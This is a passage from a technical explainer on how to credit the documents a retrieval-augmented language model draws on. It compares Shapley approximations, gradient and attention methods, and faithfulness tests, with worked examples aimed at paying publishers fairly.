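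Wang and colleagues prove that the search succeeds in two cases if it uses exact Shapley values and K is at least the number of texts responsible for the answer. In one case, the model gives the answer only when all of those texts are present, and in the other, it gives the answer whenever at least one of them is present. Many real answers fit neither case. The contract answer, for example, needs C and either A or B.

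If more than K texts are responsible, the search has to leave some out. The program can then delete the texts it found, check whether the model still gives the same answer, and search again if it does. With ten hidden instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average.

TracLLM normally uses token probabilities. If a model returns only text, TracLLM can instead compare each new answer with the original using BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. A publisher with the full prompt could therefore run the search on a closed model, but a correct answer in different words would count as a change.

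## Computing Shapley shares at an affordable cost

Dividing money requires a share for every document, not just a list of the most important ones. An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every subset of the documents, and each extra document doubles the number of subsets. Eight documents have 256 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576.

The cost depends on v. If v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, a company that runs its own model could afford to compute all 256 values for any answer that matters. It costs much more if each value requires generating and grading a new answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about $1.30 per question this way. The search company Perplexity handled about 400 million questions a month in 2025, so at that price it would have spent $520 million a month. They estimate that a small open model would have reduced this to $8.3 million, which was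 roughly Perplexity's monthly revenue at the time.

A platform that shares monthly subscription revenue needn't score every question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest scoring a random sample, and scoring 10,000 questions would cost only $13,000. This works well for large publishers. But a publisher whose page matters to one question in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, and would be paid roughly a hundred times too much if it did. Paying small publishers accurately therefore requires scoring far more questions, so the cost of each score still matters.

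### Sampling the orders

The simplest approximation averages each document's contributions over a random sample of the joining orders. With eight documents, each order passes through seven sets between the empty prompt and the full list, so ten orders need at most 72 values, including those two endpoints.

The average is correct in expectation, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the contract example, A adds 6 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half. After T orders, the standard deviation of A's estimated score is 3/√T, which is 1 after nine orders and 0.3 after a hundred. C adds 4 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score.

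*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives guarantees from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Suppose the marginal contributions all lie within a range of width r. To get all n scores within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

T ≥ r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

orders. Take eight documents and a grade from 0 to 10 that no document ever lowers. Being 95% sure that every score is within 1 point then takes 289 orders, or about 2,000 steps through sets of documents, when there are only 256 sets to evaluate. The guarantee is no help with a short list.

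Limiting the error in each passage's score is meant for long lists of passages, because the number of orders that must be sampled grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of passages. But when 200 passages share 10 points, an error of 1 point is 20 times the average share. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) instead bounds the combined error of all the scores, and the required number of orders then grows slightly faster than n.

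Pairing each order with its reverse often improves the estimate. In the contract example, A joins before B in one order and after B in the other, so a single pair gives the exact shares of 3, 3 and 4. One pair is enough whenever documents interact only two at a time. But for D, E and the copy E′, the order D, E, E′ and its reverse give 5, 5 and 0 instead of 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67.

Another shortcut, truncated sampling, stops partway through an order once the answer is nearly as good as it can get and gives the remaining documents zero for that order. It saves the most computation when documents repeat each other, but it can miss a document that makes a good answer worse, such as the page with the outdated price.

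Any of these methods can reuse a set's value when the same set comes up again, but only if the software detects the repeat. In a small test by Patel and colleagues, an exact calculation used three times as many tokens when the software treated the same documents in a different order as a new set.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates Shapley values with a linear regression like ContextCite's. But instead of counting every subset equally, it gives a set S with s documents the weight

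(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With eight documents, a set of one or seven has weight 0.125 and a set of four has weight 0.00625, a twentieth as much. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full lists. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, this means that the fit must match those two values exactly, so the scores have to add up to v(D) − v(∅).

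The contract example shows how this leads to Shapley values. With three documents, the six sets between empty and full all have the same weight. Write a, b and c for the scores, which must add up to 10. A alone is worth 6, so the fit's squared error for that set is (a − 6)². B and C together are worth 10, and the fit predicts b + c, which equals 10 − a, so the squared error is a². The first error is zero when a is 6, the amount A adds if it joins first, and the second is zero when a is 0, the amount A adds if it joins last. Their sum is smallest when a is 3. The same reasoning gives 3 for B, and both of C's errors are zero when c is 4. These scores already add up to 10, so they are the solution.

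Fitting the regression to all the subsets gives exact Shapley values but saves no computation. Fitting it to a sample, in which subsets with larger weights are more likely to appear, reduces the computation. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they could not prove that the estimates are unbiased for a limited sample. They therefore built a provably unbiased version and compared the two on predictions of people's income. They recommend the original version because it had almost no bias and a much smaller random error.

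They also recommend pairing each sampled set with its complement, the documents it leaves out. Suppose D and E are worth 10 together but nothing separately, and the retriever also returns an irrelevant page, N. If the sample consists of {D}, {E} and {E, N}, all worth zero, the best fit gives D 5, E 0 and N 5, so the irrelevant page gets half the credit. Adding {D, N}, the complement of {E}, completes the pairs and corrects the scores to 5, 5 and 0.

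*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* applies KernelSHAP to retrieved documents with at most ten prompts per document, so ten documents take at most 100 prompts instead of 1,024. It also describes repeating the regression on many random selections of the results and averaging the scores, which requires no extra prompts. In a test with five documents and 20 prompts, this came closer to the exact values than a single regression did. But five documents have only 32 subsets, so running all of them would have taken 12 more prompts.

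### Grouping similar documents

Sampling methods treat documents as interchangeable labels and ignore what they say. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use the text to reduce the number of players. Their method, Cluster Shapley, works as follows:

1. Turn each document into an embedding. In their study, a language model first extracted the part of each document that was relevant to the question.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance ε. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is zero for vectors that point the same way.
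3. Join the documents in each group into one long document and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

Six groups have 63 non-empty subsets, compared with 255 for eight separate documents. A smaller ε gives more groups and a more accurate result, but requires more computation.

The calculation between groups is the same as the first step of the Owen value, except that documents are grouped by similarity instead of ownership. Splitting each group's share equally is cruder than Owen's second step, because a document that contains an extra fact gets no more than the others in its group.

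Grouping can change the shares even when the documents in a group are identical. Grouping E with its copy E′ lowers D's share from 6.67 to 5, as with the Owen value. Ye and Yoganarasimhan would count the difference as error, but it may well be an improvement for payment, since a copy of E no longer raises D's share.

### The Amazon review study

To test the method, Ye and Yoganarasimhan chose 24 Amazon products and wrote two questions about each, based on the features reviewers mentioned most. For each of the 48 questions, they retrieved eight reviews and computed exact Shapley values from the grades of all the summaries.

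One question was about the quality of a wireless controller. The summary of all eight reviews was worth 9 points. A review that compared the controller with a defective one from another seller received 1.83, and one that mostly praised the fast shipping received 0.17. With ε at 0.05, the method grouped two reviews because both called the product great and cheap without giving details. Their exact Shapley values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave each 0.58. Over all eight reviews, the average error was 0.04.

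The table gives the results for all 48 questions. The average review was worth 1.08 points. Cost is the fraction of the 255 subsets that each method had to evaluate.

| Method | Average error in points | Average error in percent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33 | 158% | About 0 |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | About 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.70 | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
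| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.20 | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.01 | 0.04 | 7% | 77% |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasize the percentage errors, which make the equal split look far worse than the split by relevance, but in points the two splits' errors are almost the same. The percentages depend heavily on reviews that contributed very little. An equal split of the controller summary gives every review 1.125 points. By their formula, which adds 0.1 to the true value before dividing, that is an error of 354% for the review about shipping but only 37% for the best review. Overpaying useless reviews is a real fault in a payment rule, but the 158% doesn't mean typical payments were wrong by that much.

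Cluster Shapley had the largest advantage when the budget was small. Its average error was about 0.2 points, while random orders, truncated sampling and KernelSHAP all had errors above 0.4, and sampling was worse than splitting the value equally. Beyond about 150 subsets, the methods performed similarly because most groups contained only one review.

Short reviews of one product repeat each other a great deal, which suits this method. Web pages that support different parts of an answer would form fewer groups, so the method would save less. Even at 60% of the full cost, a question would cost about $0.78.

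### Which axioms survive

An approximate score can satisfy some of Shapley's axioms exactly and others only on average over repeated samples. The table applies when each set of documents has one fixed value.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Exactly | On average | Exactly | Exactly, with the same orders |
| KernelSHAP on sampled sets | Exactly | On average | Approximately, on average | Exactly, with the same sets |
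| Cluster Shapley | Exactly | Only within a group | No | Exactly, with the same groups |

When every document is scored from the same random orders, three of the four axioms hold exactly and only symmetry depends on chance. Patel and colleagues list all four as holding only in expectation, which is too pessimistic in this case. In each order, the contributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), so their averages do too. A document that adds nothing to any set gets zero in every order. Symmetry can fail because A scores more than B if A happens to join first more often.

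Additivity is exact if the same orders are used for both games. A program that scores each sentence of an answer should therefore use the same orders for every sentence, or the sentence scores may not add up to the score for the whole answer. The same applies to the sets in KernelSHAP, if the regression doesn't penalize large weights. Truncated sampling is not exactly efficient, because the small amounts it ignores are not assigned to any document.

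KernelSHAP makes the scores add up to the right total, so if sampling error makes one document's score too low, another's must be too high. This is how the irrelevant page N received 5 points. A larger sample reduces such errors.

More computing does not help Cluster Shapley in the same way. If an irrelevant page resembles a useful one closely enough to join its group, it receives half of the group's value every time. Only a smaller ε can fix this. Documents in different groups can also get different scores for the same contribution. If three copies of a page are together worth 6 and the program groups only two of them, those two get 1.5 each and the third gets 3.

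Random errors in payments are easier to accept than systematic ones because they mostly average out for a publisher with thousands of scored answers. A publisher whose useful pages are always grouped with worthless ones, however, will keep losing money.

### MaxShapley: exact shares by sorting

Patel and colleagues avoid approximation by choosing a value function whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. They use the key-point formula described earlier, which scores a set of documents by the best support it contains for each key point.

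By additivity, each key point can be a separate game. Suppose three documents support a point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best support is 0.9, so that is the amount to divide:

- All three documents provide the support from 0 to 0.3, so each gets 0.10.
- Two documents provide the support from 0.3 to 0.6, so each gets another 0.15.
- Only the best document provides the support from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets all 0.30.

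The shares are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.9. In general, sort the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, with s₀ = 0. The document in position r gets

φᵣ = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) / (n − k + 1), adding over k from 1 to r

The formula follows from the axioms. Each slice of support is available if at least one document that reaches it is present. The documents that reach a slice are interchangeable, so they share it equally, and the others get nothing.

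Cost-sharing theorists have known this rule since 1973 as a solution to the airport game, in which several planes share a runway but need different lengths. Suppose three planes need runways costing $3 million, $6 million and $9 million. Only the longest has to be built. All three planes need the first $3 million stretch, so they pay $1 million each. The two larger planes split the next $3 million, and the largest pays the last $3 million alone. The charges are $1 million, $2.5 million and $5.5 million, in the same proportions as the documents' shares.

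The players would accept the runway division more easily than the document division. Each plane's share is less than the cost of its own runway, so its owner has no reason to leave. The documents' shares divide a benefit instead of a cost, and each of the two weaker documents gets less than the 0.6 or 0.3 it could provide alone.

The value function saves the most computing time because it doesn't require the AI to generate new answers. Sorting a short list makes almost no difference, since a computer can evaluate the formula for 256 sets in an instant.

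### Testing MaxShapley

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, both of which require facts from several documents, and on 95 web search questions from MS MARCO. Each question came with six documents, and two people labelled which were relevant.

The scores were compared with the labels by taking as many top-scoring documents as there were relevant ones and computing the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both groups divided by the number in either. If a question has two relevant documents and only one of them is among the two top-scoring documents, the index is 1/3.

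On MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.88. If every question had two relevant documents, this would mean that MaxShapley found both for about 82% of the questions and one for the rest. It used 5.4% as many tokens as an exact Shapley calculation based on graded answers. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. On the full MuSiQue set of 2,417 questions, some of which require up to five facts, the average score was lower but above 0.70.

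How the model splits the answer into key points also affects the index. In a test with 30 questions from each dataset, dropping a step that removed repetitive key points raised the index on MuSiQue from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered it on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73. Anyone running a payment system would have to decide in advance whether to include this step, since it changes who gets credit.

### Fair shares of support

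MaxShapley divides support fairly, since all four axioms hold for its value function. But it doesn't measure dependence, because it never removes a document from the prompt of the model that wrote the answer. As the Berlin example showed, documents get full credit even for facts the model could have stated without them.

The method also doesn't show which of several supporting documents the model used. If two pages support a date equally well, they get equal shares, even if the answer would change without one of them but not without the other.

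The Jaccard results can't reveal this problem because the people who labelled the documents judged relevance, which is much closer to support than to dependence. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the labels better than the exact calculation did, even though the exact calculation generated new answers with documents removed. The exact scores may have been noisier, as Patel and colleagues suggest, but a measure of support should do well on such a test anyway.

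Their comparison of rankings is more informative. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between MaxShapley's rankings and the exact ones was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and lower on MS MARCO. So support and the effect of removal are clearly related on questions like these. However, the exact calculation measured changes in answer quality, which can stay the same while the answer changes, as the Lyon restaurant example showed.

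Patel and colleagues chose this design for three reasons. They want a method for paying publishers that an outside party could run using only the question, the documents and the answer, without the model's token probabilities. They also want it to be fast enough for live search, and repeated removals take the most time. Finally, they found that judges grade whole answers inconsistently, and they expect judgments about a single document and a single claim to be more stable.

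These are good reasons for using the method to reward pages that support the answer the reader sees. A publisher could reasonably argue that a page deserves payment for making an answer verifiable, even if the model could have produced the answer without that page. The method is much less suited to showing where an answer came from.

A platform with token probabilities could correct part of the problem by running the model once more without any of the documents and weighting each key point by how much less likely it becomes. The Berlin point would then get almost no weight. The platform still couldn't tell which of several supporting documents the model used.

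### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also computes exact Shapley values for a substitute, but for single tokens. It stores each token in the documents with an embedding of the text just before it. To explain a token in the answer, it looks for the stored tokens whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the text before the answer's token. A set of stored tokens is worth 1 if the closest one in the set is the same as the answer's token, and 0 otherwise.

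For example, if the answer contains "1943" and the two closest passages both continue with "1943", each gets half the credit. Exact shares take very little computation because this value function is so simple. Adding up the token scores gives a score for each sentence or document.

TokenShapley is good at finding the passage behind a particular name or number. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the source passage of each key phrase, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. But these labels record where the words appear. TokenShapley also divides a prediction that comes from the nearest stored passage, not from the language model.

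Xiao and colleagues also measured dependence directly, by removing the highest-scoring sentences from news articles and checking how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average fall was 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with eight random masks, and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64. TokenShapley's text matching identified sentences that the summaries depended on, but ContextCite's repeated removals identified more important ones when it used 64 masks.

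## Scores from gradients and attention

Removal methods must run the model separately for every prompt they test. Anyone who runs the model can also use its internal calculations, which contain information about every token in every document at once.

### What a gradient measures

A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. The log-probability of a fixed answer depends on all these numbers. The gradient lists how quickly the log-probability would change if we slightly altered each number on its own. A backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes the whole gradient at once. In timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model, a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass.

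There are two common ways to turn a token's rates of change into one score. One measures the size of the gradient, for example by adding up the rates' absolute values. The other, called gradient × input, multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The sum estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

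Gradient sizes are never negative, so, like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, they don't show whether a document made the answer more or less likely. A long, irrelevant document can also get a high score by adding up many tiny effects. Gradient × input has a sign, but it assumes that the slope stays the same as the input goes to zero. This is true of linear models, but language models are far from linear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) shows that on a linear model, gradient × input and removing one input at a time both give exact Shapley values.

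### Flat slopes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small function:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Its slope is zero at x = 2, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though f would drop from 1 to 0 if x dropped to 0.

Redundant documents can have the same effect. In the contract example, A and B both give the renewal date, which is worth 6. Let a and b measure how strongly each document is present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the date contributes 6 × min(a + b, 1). When both documents are fully present, a small change to either makes no difference, so both score zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

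The slope also shrinks as the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The network's last step turns a raw score for each candidate token into a probability p, and the slope of log p with respect to that token's raw score is 1 − p. The slope is 0.05 for the contract answer, where p is 0.95, and 0.01 for the Berlin answer, where p is 0.99. The contract raised the log-probability 449 times as much as the Berlin document did, but the slope is only five times as steep. Using the logit avoids this particular problem because its slope is 1 at every probability.

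### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution is to average the slope along a path instead of measuring it only at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which should contain no information, to the actual input x. The integrated gradients score is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where xᵢ is one number in one token's embedding and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

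In the small example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so x scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in f. For the two documents, a and b rise together, and the slope for each is 6 until both reach one half, then zero. So A and B get 3 each, the same as their Shapley values.

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. According to *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), the gap between the sum and the correct total is exactly the error in the numerical integration. This gap is easy to check because computing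 f(x) and f(x′) takes only two runs.

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. At the speeds above, 50 points take roughly as long as 250 forward passes, and exact Shapley values for eight documents take 256. Integrated gradients therefore saves little computation on a short list of documents. It is much more useful for scoring thousands of tokens individually, because the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens.

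### Sharing a cost along a path

The formula comes from cost sharing. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the theory behind it in 1974, for games with so many players that each has a negligible effect. In a cost-sharing problem, each user demands some quantity of a service. The Aumann–Shapley method raises all the demands from zero in proportion and charges each user, per unit, the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how this extends the Shapley value. If we cut every demand into pieces and treat each piece as a player, the total Shapley value of a user's pieces approaches that user's Aumann–Shapley share as the pieces get smaller.

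The Shapley–Shubik method adds each user's whole demand at once and averages over the orders, just as the Shapley value does with whole documents. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposes a method that starts by giving every user the smallest amount anyone demands and splitting that cost equally. The users who want more then split the cost of the next increase, and so on, much as planes share the cost of a runway.

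Suppose one user wants 5 units, another wants 1, and the cost is the cube of the total, 6³ = 216. The three methods divide it very differently:

| Method | User of 5 units | User of 1 unit | Axioms that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 180 | 36 | Scale invariance, average cost pricing |
| Shapley–Shubik | 170 | 46 | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity |
| Serial | 212 | 4 | Demand monotonicity, upper bound |

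Under Aumann–Shapley, every unit costs 36. Under Shapley–Shubik, the larger user adds 125 to the cost when counted first and 215 when counted second, and pays the average, 170. Under the serial method, the two users split the cost of 2 units, which is 8, and the larger user also pays the remaining 208.

The axioms in the last column come from Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. Scale invariance means that the shares don't depend on the units of measurement. Demand monotonicity means that a user who demands more never pays less. The other two axioms apply when the cost depends only on the total quantity. Average cost pricing then charges everyone the same price per unit, and the upper bound limits how much a small user can pay because of other people's large demands. Friedman and Moulin also require additivity and a share of zero for users who never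 affect the cost. With those requirements, they prove that the pairs in the table are the only combinations of the four axioms that any rule can satisfy. (Scale invariance and demand monotonicity alone also allow unequal weights on the orders. Symmetry removes these and leaves Shapley–Shubik.)

Scale invariance is essential here because a developer could double every number in the embeddings and halve the weights that multiply them without changing the model's behavior. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, points out that Friedman and Moulin's serial method is not scale invariant. Its scores for embeddings would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

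Integrated gradients is scale invariant but lacks demand monotonicity, so a document's credit can fall when the document improves. This could be a serious fault in a payment rule. Suppose an answer needs two documents and is worth as much as the weaker one, min(x₁, x₂). With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the second document gets all the credit, 0.5. If its publisher improves it to a strength of 3, the answer's value rises to 1, but the first document is now the weaker one and gets all the credit, leaving the second with none. Shapley–Shubik gives each document 0.25 before the improvement and 0.5 after it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective in such cases, but for payment, a method that doesn't punish improvement seems much better.

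The Aumann–Shapley method has one advantage for payment. It assigns the larger user in the table a total of 180, whether that user registers as one user or as five users of one unit each. Shapley–Shubik assigns it 170 as a single user, but if it registered as five, everyone would be assigned 36 and the five together would have 180. When publishers are sharing revenue, that difference would give some of them a reason to split their pages.

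### From tokens to documents

Integrated gradients satisfies versions of all four of Shapley's axioms when it scores the individual numbers in the embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method of its kind to do so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four new theorems that identify the method by other sets of axioms.

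Adding up the scores within each document preserves efficiency and additivity. But the null player axiom can fail for whole documents. Suppose x and y measure the strengths of two documents, and the output is

y + xy(1 − x)

Adding the whole first document never changes the output, because x(1 − x) is zero when x is 0 and when x is 1. But the output changes when the document is partly present, so integrated gradients gives it a score of −0.17 and gives the other document 1.17. For the same reason, two documents that are interchangeable when each is either fully present or absent can get different scores, so symmetry can fail too.

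These scores depend on how the network responds to partly present documents, which don't correspond to any real text. For example, no word lies halfway between the vector for "renewal" and a vector of zeros. Integrated gradients would give exact Shapley values if, for every combination of document strengths, the output equalled the average output over prompts that include each document independently with probability equal to its strength. There is no reason to expect a real network to behave that way.

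### Choosing a baseline

The baseline replaces the empty prompt, so it affects both the total and each document's share. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. No real text has such embeddings, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural limit.

Other researchers replace the document with a baseline made from the embedding of a special marker. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* compares four baselines on two retrievers. The unknown-word marker gave the most faithful scores, with a faithfulness of 0.50 on one retriever and 0.73 on the other. The other three baselines, which included zeros and the padding marker, reached 0.41 to 0.46 on the first retriever and 0.61 to 0.68 on the second. The choice of baseline therefore matters, but these retrievers only match documents to questions,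 so a different baseline may be best for a model that writes answers.

None of these baselines is the same as having no document. A contract replaced by 300 unknown-word markers still takes up 300 positions in the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested integrated gradients on language models, with 20 points and an end-of-text marker as the baseline. They deleted sentences from the prompt in order of score and measured how quickly the answer became less likely. On questions that require multi-step reasoning, the area under the resulting curve for Llama 3 8B was 0.47 with integrated gradients and 0.34 with scores found by removing each sentence (lower is better). This test favours removal, because the scoring and the test both replaced sentences with the same marker, but the gap is large.

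They also added irrelevant sentences to mathematics questions and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares. Integrated gradients beat every removal method on three of four models, but on Llama 3 8B it covered only 16% of the relevant sentences, compared with 44% for the best removal method. A method whose accuracy varies this much between models needs testing on each one before use.

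Walker and Ewetz also account for later parts of an answer drawing on earlier ones. Their method scores the earlier sentences of the answer along with the prompt, then passes each earlier sentence's credit back to the parts of the prompt it drew on. This improved the deletion-test results of every method they tried, lowering the figure for integrated gradients from 0.47 to 0.41. But it discards negative scores and rescales the rest to sum to one for each sentence, so it gives proportions rather than amounts.

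### Attention weights

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. As the model generates a token, each head assigns the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average the information at their positions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

The simplest attention score averages these weights over all heads and all answer tokens, then adds them up for each document. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the weights anyway.

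An attention weight measures how much information a head takes from a position, but not how the rest of the network uses it. After the first layer, each position also holds information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on one document may partly reflect the content of another. Because the weights always add up to 1, the documents can get as much attention when the model could answer without them as when it depends on them completely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and in which large changes to the weights often had little effect on the output.

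Averaging also gives every head equal weight, although heads serve different functions. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model reads a report of a football game and lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attends mostly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. The token with the highest average score appears arbitrary.

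### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed Attribution with Attention (AT2) to find out which heads are informative. AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and computes a document's score as

φᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × aₕᵢ

where aₕᵢ is the total weight that head h gives to document i's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

The coefficients come from removal experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model on each one under 32 random masks. Each mask hid any given token with probability ½. They chose the coefficients so that the sum of the remaining tokens' scores correlated as closely as possible with the logit of the answer's probability. AT2 learns one set of coefficients and applies it to new answers, whereas ContextCite fits a new linear model to every answer.

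Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the software recomputes the attention weights. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for each answer, so the trained method uses less compute in total after about 2,000 answers. A search company would score that many within minutes, though it would have to train new coefficients for each new model.

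Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and three kinds of question answering, using Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They checked how well its scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sources and the five highest-scoring sources. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a score based on gradient size, and roughly matched ContextCite with many masks. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed very poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

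AT2 was the only one of the three trained to predict the effects of removals, so it isn't surprising that it beat the other two. But the result shows that attention contains enough information to predict those effects. The test did not include integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that AT2 is better than every gradient method.

AT2's scores have two weaknesses as a basis for payment: they have no fixed unit, and they needn't add up to the answer's value. Both arise because the training rewards only correlation, which stays the same if all the scores for an answer are doubled. Rescaling the scores for each answer would correct the total but break additivity, as it does with Banzhaf values.

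AT2's other weakness is in handling redundant documents, because it scores them using only attention in the full prompt. If two pages give the same date and the informative heads attend mainly to the first, that page will get most of the credit, even if the model would have used the second just as well without the first.

### MIRAGE

MIRAGE uses gradients to produce citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe two steps:

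1. Find the tokens in the answer that depend on the documents. MIRAGE compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without all the documents, and keeps the tokens where they differ most. By default, the difference must be at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.
2. Trace each of these tokens to the documents. MIRAGE finds the token the model would have preferred without the documents, then computes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities. It cites the documents that contain the tokens with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%.

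In one example, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents, and MIRAGE traces the change to the word "few" in document 1. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each token selected in the first step.

The first step is a sensible way to avoid crediting documents for words like "the". But the default threshold is relative to the answer, so some tokens will usually be above it even if the documents barely affected any of them. The Berlin document could therefore still get a citation. A fixed threshold would avoid this, and Qi and colleagues also tested one set using human labels.

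On 1,144 questions in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time with the default threshold and 86.7% with the fixed one. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checked whether each document implied the answer reached 84.2%, using machine translation. On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 out of 100 for one model, compared with 30.6 for the citations the model wrote itself. For another model, the scores were closer, at 27.6 and 26.0.

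All these tests measure support, because the human labellers and the checking model judged only whether a document backed the statement. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a document explains that entering a code stops an alarm that has gone off by accident, and the model writes that entering the code prevents false alarms. The model's own citation and the checking model both point to that document, while MIRAGE cites nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, since the document doesn't support the statement. But the model may well have made the statement because it misread the document, in which case a measure of dependence should have identified the document. Deleting the document and recomputing the statement's probability would have shown whether the statement depended on it.

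### Who can compute these scores

Gradients require the model's weights and enough memory for a backward pass. Attention scores require access to the network's internal calculations. The company that runs a model can use these methods, and so can anyone with an open-weight model, but a publisher or auditor who sees only a closed model's answers can't. Van Dort and Heuss list this need for access among the drawbacks of methods that use the model's internals, along with the computation they require.

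An outsider could instead give the same documents and answer to an open model and compute the scores from that model. Qi and colleagues warn that this would probably make the results less valid, because the open model might never have written that answer. The leave-one-out experiments in *AttriBoT* suggest that a smaller model from the same family can be a good substitute, but this is only possible if the company has released one. Otherwise, the scores show which documents the open model depends on, and the closed model may depend on different ones.

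## Tests of faithfulness and the methods compared

Each of these methods can produce scores for any answer, but there are no known true scores to check them against. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match the model's actual dependence on its documents, by using the scores to make predictions. The two most common tests remove documents and measure whether the answer changes as predicted.

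### Top-k drop

Top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when we remove the k highest-scoring documents:

top-k drop = log p(R | D, q) − log p(R | D without the top k, q)

A larger drop means that the method found documents that matter more.

In the contract example, A and B both give the renewal date, worth 6, and C gives the price, worth 4. Suppose these values are log-probabilities, measured from the empty prompt. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, so C ranks first. Removing C causes a drop of 4, while removing only A or only B causes none. With k = 2, the top-ranked documents are C and either A or B. Removing them still causes a drop of 4, because the remaining document supplies the date. Removing A and B instead would cause a drop of 6.

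No ranking here can produce the largest possible drop for both k = 1 and k = 2, because the single document whose removal causes the largest drop isn't in the pair whose removal does. A method can therefore fall short of the largest possible drop even if it computes its scores perfectly.

### The linear datamodeling score

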